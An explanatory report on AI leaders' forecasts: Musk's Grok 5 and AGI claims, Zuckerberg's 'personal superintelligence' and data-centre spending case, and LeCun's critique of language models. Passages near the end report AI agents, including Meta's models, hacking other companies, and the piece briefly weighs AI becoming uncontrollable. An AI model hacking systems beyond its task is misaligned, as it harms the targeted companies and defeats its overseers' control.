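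The 10 percent is the only probability among his claims about AGI, and it is hard to reconcile with what he had told Tangen. If Musk expected Grok 5 to be the smartest AI in the world in early 2026 but gave it only a 10 percent chance of being AGI, he can't have given any other model of the time a much better chance. So in November 2025 he must have thought it very unlikely that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. He had once called this probable, and he didn't announce that he had changed his mind.

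A few weeks later, Musk told staff at a meeting that xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026. This account is second-hand, since Gizmodo took it from Business Insider, and xAI answered Gizmodo's questions only with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The 2026 date doesn't contradict his 10 percent estimate for Grok 5, because xAI could have followed Grok 5 with a better model before the end of the year. Musk also told staff at the meeting that the company was getting $20 billion to $30 billion in funding a year. Telling employees about both a historic goal and the money to pursue it is a good way to keep them, whatever he privately thought the odds were.

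In September 2026, Musk replied without hedging that AGI would be Grok 5. But IT之家 reports that in the same exchange he said only that Grok 5 would "perhaps" surpass everything then available. Read literally, he was more certain that Grok 5 would be AGI than that it would beat its rivals. A one-line answer to a stranger on X probably shouldn't be read that closely, and it is poor evidence that his estimate had risen from 10 percent to near certainty.

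### When is Grok 5 coming out?

As of 7 December 2026, xAI had not released Grok 5. The last row of the table is a forecast about beating a rival, but it implies a release date.

| Said | Grok 5 expected | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | By the end of 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Up to about 4 months |
| November 2026 | Ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in perhaps two or three months | 2 to 3 months |

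Between the first and last of these, the expected date moved 12 to 13 months later in just under 14 months, a slippage of about 0.9 months per month. It slipped this much even though a release date should be much easier to predict than AGI, since xAI decides what to train and when to publish it.

Part of the reason is that Grok 5 has changed. 凤凰网 reports that in April 2026 Musk said xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus II data centre, including one with six trillion parameters and another with ten trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. In August he said xAI planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, hoping to create the world's best AI engineer. Meanwhile, a team that included Starlink and Starship engineers spent six to eight months rewriting xAI's training software from scratch. The model released as Grok 5 may therefore be quite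 different from the one he gave a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI.

Musk has been optimistic about xAI's smaller models too. In June 2026 he promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). In September he expected Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, to finish training within days, but versions of it were still in beta testing in early December. If Grok 5 takes as long to go from training to release, its training would have to be nearly finished already for it to be released by February 2027.

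### Catching up with Claude

Musk's comparisons with Anthropic's models have become less favourable to Grok. In June 2026 he said early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Claude Opus and perhaps ahead of it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that when the model came out in July, he called it "Opus-class" but faster and cheaper. By September he ranked the newer Grok 4.7 level with Opus 5.0 but not with Opus 5.1, and he expected to need Grok 4.9 to match Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October he confirmed that a product called Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some tasks (Miranda, 2026, *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*).

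Then on 10 November he wrote that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He thought Grok 5 should overtake Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months, or between 10 January and 10 February 2027. This is one of his easier forecasts to check, because independent testers can run both models on the same tasks. It is also a much smaller claim than AGI, because if AGI will arrive with Grok 5, then Opus 5.5 isn't AGI, and a model could beat it comfortably without being AGI either.

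Musk's candour about Grok 4.8 makes it harder to argue that he just praises whatever he is selling. It did him little harm, though, because he paired it with a promise about the next model. He tends to be realistic about models he can already test and very hopeful about the next one.

A shortage of chips is no longer an obvious explanation for xAI's position. 凤凰网, citing SpaceX's filings with the US securities regulator, reports that Colossus II also supplies computing power to Anthropic, under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. That is more than three times the number Musk once said Grok 3 would need. SpaceX may have good financial reasons for the deal, but it would be unlikely to sell so much computing power to the leader if it thought more of it was all it needed to reach AGI first.

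### Why build it at all?

Musk warned about AI before he began selling it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Less than a month later, it emerged that he was already building his own AI project. Gizmodo concludes that he was never really worried and just resented OpenAI's lead. The timing does look bad, but he could have feared AI and also not wanted a rival to control it. He was still warning about it in October 2024, when he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent while raising billions for xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*).

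When The Economist asked him about this in July 2026, he said he couldn't see any way to stop AI's momentum. He said he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, people from OpenAI had then left to found Anthropic, and both companies had sped AI up, which he hadn't intended. Since everything seemed to lead to faster AI, he could either be sad or "join the club". He added that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was enormous abundance. He said the risk was "not zero", and when later asked whether he still believed in the 10 to 20 percent, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

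Musk gives two different reasons for joining in, "I can't stop it" and "I wouldn't stop it." The first is weaker than it sounds, because every developer can say that the others would go ahead anyway, and together they create the race that each calls unstoppable. Musk's own account of OpenAI shows how a new entrant can speed up that race. The second reason depends on how he weighs abundance against a chance of disaster that he no longer puts a number on. Both reasons are more persuasive if AGI is close. If it were thirty years away, governments would have time to agree on limits, and it would be harder to defend joining in as the only option left.

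In August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody will be able to control AI, it hardly matters who builds it first. Musk's comments to The Economist suggest an answer. He doesn't expect people to be in charge of something vastly smarter than they are, any more than chimpanzees are in charge of people, but he thinks its makers can try to give it good values first. He believes that a curious and "maximally truth-seeking" AI will want humanity to flourish.

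Musk's argument is coherent, but it depends on an AI keeping its values after people lose control of it, and on xAI choosing better values than its competitors would. Musk gave little support for either. He described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as very principled and said that nobody he had met at the company had set off his "evil detector", which makes it hard to see why xAI must reach AGI before Anthropic does.

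## What does Mark Zuckerberg mean by personal superintelligence, and when does he expect it?

Mark Zuckerberg uses "personal superintelligence" to mean very capable AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. Unlike Musk, he has never named a year for it. The closest he has come was in an August 2026 essay, where he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He has put more effort into arguing that Meta should build data centres as if superintelligence were coming soon, even if it turns out to take longer.

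### From general intelligence to superintelligence

Zuckerberg's first stated goal was AGI. In January 2024 he announced on Instagram that Meta would build general intelligence and release it openly if it could do so responsibly, but he gave no date. He told The Verge that he had no short definition of AGI, cared most about breadth of ability, and doubted that crossing any particular threshold would feel profound.

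Zuckerberg's first dated predictions were about AI writing code. On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, he said that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level software engineer. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would write most of the code for Meta's research on its Llama models within 12 to 18 months (that is, by October 2026).

The January forecast was roughly right about Meta's rivals, whose coding agents spread quickly over the next year and a half. But Meta released nothing comparable in 2025. A mid-level engineer also does more than write code, and Zuckerberg never said which parts of the job the AI had to do. The April forecast is hard to check from outside the company. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, listed payments for other companies' AI among the main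 reasons for rising costs. If much of that AI was writing code, Meta's engineers were relying on competitors' AI.

Zuckerberg replaced "general intelligence" with "superintelligence" in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) published in full. "As the pace of AI progress accelerates, developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he wrote. The memo put all of Meta's work on large models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. It also introduced eleven researchers Meta had hired from other AI companies. The latest Llama models had disappointed, and Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, as part of the deal to hire him, so Zuckerberg had good reason to make the goal sound grand and close. But he also made a more modest promise that outsiders could check, to start research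 on models that would "get to the frontier in the next year or so".

A month later, on 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence, previously "coming into sight", was "now in sight". His one reason was that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, a process he called slow but undeniable. Self-improvement would be important evidence, because an AI that speeds up its own development could make progress accelerate. But he gave no example or rate of improvement, and the process may remain slow.

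Zuckerberg also writes in the letter that "the rest of this decade seems likely to be the decisive period" for whether superintelligence empowers individuals or replaces "large swaths of society". This is a prediction about when its direction will be decided, not when it will arrive. If that choice has to be made by 2030, he presumably expects superintelligence to be close by then. But the sentence could still be true if superintelligence arrived in 2035, provided companies and governments had settled its direction beforehand.

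### What "personal" adds

In the letter, Zuckerberg said that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He instead wanted a personal superintelligence that would take its goals from its user. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming given how much he was spending. The letter's examples, such as being a better friend, are indeed much more modest than what most people claim for superintelligence.

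In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he developed the idea into a theory of safety. He argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what is good, and that it would be safer for billions of people to have agents that compete with and check one another. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, objects that he skips the case where everyone has access but some have much more of it. That case is likely under his own plan, which offers everyone a free version and auctions extra computing power.

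Self-improving AI is a harder problem for the theory. Zuckerberg accepts that such a system might get 100 times more intelligence out of the same hardware and so outweigh everyone else combined. His solution is for the labs to give self-improvement enough computing power to stay competitive, while people direct the "significant majority". Suppose, though, that self-improving systems get a tenth of all computing power and use it 100 times as efficiently as everyone's personal agents. They would then have about 92 percent of the effective total:

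$$\frac{0.1 \times 100}{0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.92.$$

People would direct most of the hardware but very little of the intelligence. To restore the balance, the labs would have to pass each efficiency gain on to people's agents quickly, and Zuckerberg doesn't explain what would make them do so.

He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, AI companies will by then have aligned AI with individuals' interests, because people won't adopt agents they don't trust. Meta's own history is a reason to doubt this. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, yet the company took a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to settle claims about the safety of young users (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

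### How would anyone know it had arrived?

"Personal" describes whom the AI serves, individuals rather than only a government, for example, and leaves open how capable it must be. An assistant that ran errands for two billion people would be personal without being superintelligent. Zuckerberg's examples require very different levels of ability. In the August essay, his own agent plans recipes for baking with his daughter, which ordinary chatbots could do years ago. But he also expects everyone to have a tutor "with a PhD in every subject" and AI that discovers drugs to cure a relative's disease.

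Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in the June 2025 memo. Fortune, which published the memo, explained the term as AI beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote of "superintelligence beyond human capacity" but did not say whether he meant one person's capacity or all of humanity's.

The word is also used for products. *Meta’s CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It* (South, 2026) calls Muse Spark, the first model from the new division, Meta's "first superintelligence model", although nobody claimed that it surpassed people in most intellectual work. In September 2026 Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, which can browse the web, send emails and book trips for its user. According to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the October earnings call, Zuckerberg presented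 the agent as the product that embodies personal superintelligence and said its most common use was shopping.

Zuckerberg judged the launch by the number of users, how often they came back and what they bought. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that he expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps. These are sensible measures of a consumer product, but Muse could do well on all of them without being smarter than its users. Meta could therefore claim to have delivered personal superintelligence to billions of people, and critics would have no agreed test to disprove it.

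### The case for building early

Zuckerberg argues that Meta should spend heavily even if the timing of superintelligence is uncertain. On the October 2025 earnings call, he said that some people expected it in a few years and others in "5, 7 years, or longer", according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Without choosing between these forecasts, he said Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases. A month earlier, on the Access podcast, he had said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk, because a company that planned for superintelligence in five years might find that it was possible in three.

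| | Superintelligence comes early | Superintelligence comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Meta builds early | Meta has the computing power to compete | Spare capacity goes to feeds and ads or to outside customers; at worst, Meta takes a loss and builds less for a couple of years |
| Meta builds late | Meta misses the most important change in its industry | Meta saves money, but its apps stay short of computing power |

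Let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence comes early, $L$ what Meta loses if it is unprepared for that, and $C$ the net cost of having built too soon. Building early is the better bet when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If being unprepared would be ten times as bad as overbuilding, building early makes sense when the chance of superintelligence arriving soon is above about 9 percent. If the two would be equally bad, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Zuckerberg might therefore build early even if he thinks superintelligence is fairly unlikely to arrive soon, so his spending is poor evidence that he expects it to.

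The argument depends on $L$ being large and $C$ being small. $L$ is large only if having the computing power early would put Meta among the leaders. Llama 4 gives reason to doubt this, because Meta already had far more computing power than most AI developers and still made a disappointing model.

$C$ is small if Meta can put spare capacity to good use, and there is some evidence that it can. Zuckerberg said on the October 2025 call that Meta had repeatedly built what it thought was an aggressive amount of capacity and then run short, and that its apps and ads were "compute-starved". Li said that a new model for choosing ads, which used more computing power and data than earlier ones, had raised conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants) on Instagram by more than 2 percent in tests. Meta's ad revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a 1 percent gain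 would be worth about $600 million a quarter.

Meta's overall figures are less impressive. Its revenue grew 26 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 26 percent again in the following year, while its quarterly capital expenditure rose 80 percent, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. This doesn't refute Zuckerberg, since data centres under construction can't improve ads yet and much of the computing power goes into training models. But Meta hasn't had a large surplus of computing power, so nobody has tested what it would do with one. Li also said the largest ad models cost too much to run every time Meta shows an ad, so Meta uses them to train smaller ones. At some point the extra computing power must cost more than the extra sales it brings in, though Zuckerberg says Meta is nowhere near that point.

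Selling surplus computing power is a weaker fallback than advertising. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its computing power at well above what it had paid, but those offers came during a shortage. If superintelligence is late because AI has disappointed, other companies will have surpluses too, and prices will fall just when Meta needs to sell. Advertisers will want better results whether or not superintelligence arrives.

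Chips also wear out and go out of date. Since 2025 Meta's accounts have assumed that many of its servers last five and a half years. A server bought in 2026 would be near the end of its life by 2031 or 2032, slightly before superintelligence would arrive on the seven-year estimate Zuckerberg mentioned. In that case building early would give Meta no head start in chips, though it would still have the buildings and power connections. Li's plan for 2028 and beyond allows for this. She said in July 2026 that Meta would build data centres and networks now and choose the servers later.

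Meanwhile, being wrong would now cost Meta more. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later, while debt rose from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion. Investors were uneasy from the start. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that the share price plunged after the October 2025 call. Analysts had told Fortune (2025) that August that investors wanted better products that sold more ads, with superintelligence only a means to that. The spare-capacity argument suits them because, if it holds, ad sales would grow even if superintelligence never comes. But Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, so he can continue even if the argument fails to persuade them.

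### What changed in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 only that the new division's first models would be "good", and that Meta forecast capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for the year, compared with $72 billion in 2025. Meta released Muse Spark in the spring, and on the first-quarter earnings call Zuckerberg pledged to bring personal superintelligence to billions of people.

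Zuckerberg was a little more specific about dates in the summer. In July he said it was "extremely unlikely" that billions of people wouldn't have a personal agent five years later, though he added "or whatever period of time you want". That forecast covers the whole industry and agents in general, which need not be superintelligent. In August he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years".

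PPC Land points out that the August essay has no timeline or target date for superintelligence. It names no year, but Zuckerberg does say "a few years" as his own view. On the October 2025 call, ten months earlier, he had given that figure as the short end of a range of other people's opinions. If "a few" means two to five, he now expects superintelligence between 2028 and 2031. He didn't say what changed his mind, and because his earlier claims had no date, it is impossible to calculate how far his forecast has slipped, if at all.

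The memo's deadline for reaching the frontier, "the next year or so," has passed. Meta released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, in mid-October 2026, more than fifteen months after the memo. That is roughly on time if Muse Wonder is at the frontier, but in November the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it 44 on its index of model ability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta has clearly recovered from Llama 4 but hasn't caught up with the leading models.

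The Muse agent has been more successful. *扎克伯格杀回来了，但Meta还没赢* (董, 2026) reports that Americans downloaded it five million times in its first 22 days, while ChatGPT's app took 56 days to reach the same number. After six weeks, more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. But each user needs so much computing power that Meta has not yet launched it worldwide. Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as efficient by about October 2027. Serving two billion people instead of ten million would take 200 times as much computing power at today's efficiency, or 20 times as much after a tenfold improvement.

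This efficiency target is more precise than anything he has said about superintelligence. On the same call, he said he thought making models larger would be enough to reach superintelligence, which Yann LeCun had long denied while at Meta. Zuckerberg didn't say how much larger they would need to be, or by when.

### What happened to the promise of openness

Zuckerberg has kept only part of his 2024 promise to release general intelligence openly. Anyone could download the Llama models, but in the July 2025 letter he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would bring new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might soon release less. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", which confirmed that it had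 paused.

Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. It is small enough to run on a personal computer, while developers had to go through Meta to use the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). By October Meta had a second open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, but it planned to sell access to its best model, Muse Wonder, rather than release the weights.

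Safety may be part of the reason, but Meta also has a commercial one. Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Publishing the parameters of Meta's best model would give such a lead away.

Zuckerberg also wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta does let people use Muse Wonder through its products, but they depend on its servers and can lose access or face a higher price, whereas they could keep running a model they had downloaded. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones. Meta's models had recently hacked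 other companies, and Anthony Aguirre, who leads the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something exponentially smarter.

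## Do Meta's AI leaders agree on how far off human-level AI is?

They disagreed in 2025. On 8 July, eight days after Zuckerberg's memo about superintelligence, Yann LeCun told a conference that he could not imagine even getting onto a good path to human-level AI in less than five years. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. He thinks large language models (LLMs), which power ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, will never reach human level just by getting bigger. Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg had just put in charge of Meta's AI, had taken the job to build better LLMs. Wang expects Meta's models to become superintelligent but has not said when.

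### Why LeCun thinks language models will fall short

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun argued in March 2024 that an intelligent system must understand the physical world, remember things for a long time, reason and plan. He said LLMs could do these things only in a primitive way, if at all. An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. LeCun compared this to a distracted person answering an easy question without thinking.

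He also argued that text contains too little information about the world. He estimated that the largest LLMs had learned from about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has seen

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2 \times 10^{7}) \approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes},$$

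or about 50 times as much. Fridman objected that text is already compressed and may hold much more knowledge per byte than video. People who are blind from birth are another problem for the estimate, since they take in far fewer bytes and are just as intelligent.

By July 2025 LeCun was making a weaker claim, that a four-year-old had seen about as much information as the biggest LLMs had read, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). But if the child and the LLM get equal amounts of data and only the child learns how objects behave, the problem must be the kind of data or how LLMs learn from it, which was always the more important part of his argument.

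At the same conference, LeCun said that an LLM uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer yes or no, it can't use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. He has also argued that its errors accumulate. The software company Lokad sets out the reasoning on its blog. If each token has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the chance of getting $n$ tokens in a row right is $(1-p)^n$. With one error per thousand tokens on average, that chance is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 percent for 10,000.

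### World models

LeCun wants to build AI around a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing one that reaches its goal. *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024) gives the example of tidying a bedroom. A person can picture the result of picking up the clothes and doesn't need to practise first.

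LeCun and his colleagues tried for about ten years, without success, to get systems to learn a world model by predicting the next frames of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next word. If a camera pans across a room, a system can guess that there will be a wall but not the texture of the carpet, so trying to predict every pixel forces it to work on details nobody could predict.

His solution is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a complete image or video into a short abstract description, and does the same for a version with parts missing. A second network then predicts the complete version's description from the incomplete version's. The system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, so it can leave out the carpet's texture. The main difficulty is that the encoder can end up giving every video the same description, which makes the predictions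 perfectly accurate but useless.

LeCun's estimate seems to have shortened a little during 2024, though he worded the target differently each time. In March he said it would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to get all the missing abilities working together, because researchers would run into problems nobody had seen yet. In October he said "years", "if not a decade", and added that Zuckerberg kept asking him how long it would take. Around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, he put AGI several years away but not decades, according to The Decoder.

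### How the argument has fared

LeCun made his most testable claims in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in the spring of 2025. According to *Yann LeCun* (2025), a Chinese version of the interview, he said LLMs might come to feel like having someone with a PhD sitting beside you, but they would only have an enormous memory and couldn't invent solutions to new problems. He also said scaling would not produce human-level AI within two years, or by the spring of 2027.

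LeCun's claim about invention is already wrong in mathematics, as the Riemann proof and OpenAI's hundreds of results from October 2026 show. In Seoul that month, he said that today's AI reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He had hinted at the exception for mathematics in July 2025, when he called it a "special case" because people do it by writing their thoughts down.

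LeCun explains the exception in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, by pointing out that computers can check programs and proofs automatically. He also says that systems which generate many answers and pick the best are no longer pure LLMs. That may be technically right, but it makes his forecast harder to refute, because if adding search to an LLM turns it into something else, no achievement by such a system can count against his claim about LLMs. The label doesn't matter to AI companies, and LLMs with search and automatic checking are a fairly direct extension of what they were already building.

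The argument about accumulating errors is now the weakest, because its formula assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. Even if each line were a single token, a model that never corrected itself would need an error rate below one in 24 million to have an even chance of getting the whole proof right. Claude much more likely made many errors and fixed them when the checker rejected them. The point about fixed computation is also much weaker now, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token still takes the same amount of computation, but the model can use more tokens on a hard question.

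LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, extra reasoning hardly reduced the leading models' visual mistakes, roughly as one would expect if LLMs can think in words but have a poor grasp of what they see. But the exam used still pictures and didn't test whether a model can predict the results of its own actions, the ability LeCun cares about most. His favourite examples of it are a 10-year-old clearing the dinner table and a 17-year-old learning to drive in about 20 hours.

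Someone can accept LeCun's list of missing abilities without accepting his dates. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named several of the same gaps, including long-term memory and planning, and thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. But he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within the decade, according to Fortune (2026). The date depends on how long the breakthroughs take, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

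### What Wang and the others have said

Wang set out his views on superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, three months before he joined Meta. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They treat it as a national security issue because a sudden advance could upset the balance of power between states, and capable AI could help criminals hack or make viruses. They write in the abstract that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence, but they give no date there.

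Wang has been enthusiastic about building superintelligence at Meta but vague about when it will arrive. In September 2025 he said that the lab's researchers were building models that would "ultimately be superintelligent" (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta’s 28-year-old billionaire prodigy*). His only dated forecast in that interview was that the code engineers were writing would be obsolete within five years. That forecast is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, since a model could replace all of that code and still be unable to do physical tasks such as clearing a table. In February 2026 he gave a speech in India about personal superintelligence (The Singju Post, 2026, *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)*).

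Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta hired from OpenAI, sets the lab's scientific agenda, according to SuanNi's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*. He doesn't seem to have said publicly when he expects human-level AI to arrive. His forecast would be more informative than Wang's because he has worked on leading models as a researcher.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, talks more about AI's usefulness than about when AGI will arrive. In a July 2026 interview, he said he believed in scaling laws, the regular relationships between computing power and a model's performance, but that many human tasks don't need ever more intelligence (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*). He expects companies to combine a few very intelligent, expensive models with many cheaper ones, and thinks consumers will soon stop caring which model they're using. On this view,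 Meta could do well whether AGI came in 2028 or 2038.

| Date | Speaker | Target | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | LeCun | All the missing abilities working together | At least 10 years, probably much more |
| October 2024 | LeCun | A working system built on world models | Years, perhaps 10 |
| About December 2024 | LeCun | AGI | Several years, not decades |
| March 2025 | Wang, before joining Meta | Superintelligence | None given |
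| Spring 2025 | LeCun | Human-level AI by scaling LLMs | Never, and certainly not within 2 years |
| July 2025 | LeCun | A good path to human-level AI | At least 5 years, perhaps 10 or more |
| July 2025 | LeCun | AI that matches or surpasses people in nearly all domains | Possibly within 10 years |
| September 2025 | Wang | Today's code becomes obsolete | Within 5 years |
| September 2025 | Wang | Superintelligent models | "Ultimately" |
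| Spring 2026 | LeCun, after leaving Meta | Confidence that AI is on a good path to human level | 5 years at the very best |
| July 2026 | Bosworth | Continued gains from scaling | None given |
| August 2026 | Zuckerberg | People can use superintelligence | "The next few years" |

In July 2025, LeCun said that being on a good path to human-level AI was at least five years away, and that it would probably take more than ten because research "is almost always harder than we think". Digital Watch, in the summary it published above the transcript, misreported this as a forecast of human-level AI within five to ten years.

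### Dates, methods and words

In 2025, Meta's AI leaders disagreed most sharply about method. LeCun thought human-level AI needed a different architecture, while Wang's new lab was scaling up LLMs. It's less clear that they disagreed about dates, because only LeCun gave any. He accepted that AI might match people in nearly everything by 2035, which is compatible with superintelligence being "in sight" if that phrase can mean ten years away.

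LeCun didn't object to the spending either. He told Kantrowitz in 2025 that most of Meta's investment was meant to run AI products for perhaps a billion users, and that Meta would need the data centres even if no new kind of AI arrived within three years. So he and Zuckerberg could both support building the data centres while disagreeing about what would eventually run on them.

Zuckerberg's and LeCun's dates first conflicted in August 2026, when Zuckerberg wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence in the next few years. If that means 2028 to 2031, it is before or just after the earliest date by which LeCun thinks anyone will know how to build it. They can't both be right if Zuckerberg means superintelligence in the usual sense. But if he counts a very good personal assistant as superintelligence, LeCun could accept Zuckerberg's date without changing his own forecast.

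LeCun's dislike of the term AGI matters less. He told Manyika that human intelligence isn't general but specialised for survival, and gave as evidence that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. He prefers "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) for the kind of intelligence found in animals and people, and Meta's research lab used this term too, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* explains. Yet he said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. Most people mean this by AGI, so his forecasts can be compared with other AGI forecasts.

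### The reorganisation and LeCun's departure

The June 2025 reorganisation put the Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), where LeCun worked, into Wang's new division. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, warned that Meta's many AI scientists might not like having a leader who wasn't a computer scientist. The change took no staff from LeCun, who told the conference a week later that he had the best job in the company because nobody reported to him. But FAIR now belonged to a division whose main purpose was to build better LLMs, although LeCun had said in 2024 that FAIR no longer used them.

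Bosworth's account of Llama 4 suggests why Zuckerberg wanted a change. He said Meta had used up its promising ideas on Llama 3 and had nobody exploring new ones for the next model, so it fell behind on techniques such as reasoning. FAIR was doing long-term research, but on world models, which couldn't help Llama in time. By June 2026 Wang's division had produced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Meta's most credible model yet. That supports Zuckerberg's choice as a way to improve Meta's products, but Muse Spark is too far from human level to show which method will reach it.

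LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. In spring 2026, Brown University (2026) reported a lecture in which he called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human level "complete BS". *Yann LeCun Declares LLMs a 'Dead End' for Human-Level AI* reports that he added that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

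LeCun's best case had therefore moved from about July 2030 to the spring of 2031 in roughly nine months, slipping by about one month for every month that passed. Musk's forecast for AI smarter than all humans together has also stayed five years away, though nine months is too short a period to conclude much from the similarity. LeCun's forecast is also easier to defend, because a best case should stay five years away until somebody finds the right path.

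LeCun has been more outspoken about safety since he left. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents of AI agents hacking other companies were preventable and happened because developers had tested the agents in badly designed environments. In Seoul he said that AI improves gradually and in different fields at different times, so no system could suddenly take over. His long timeline makes this easier to believe but doesn't imply it, because progress could be slow for ten years and then very fast.

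### When the forecast changes because the staff did

LeCun had supplied most of Meta's dated forecasts of human-level AI, all fairly cautious, and after he left the only time horizon came from Zuckerberg. A departure like this can shift a company's overall forecast even if nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new about AI. For example, if one leader expects human-level AI in four years and another expects it in ten, their average is seven years, but it drops to four if the second leader resigns.

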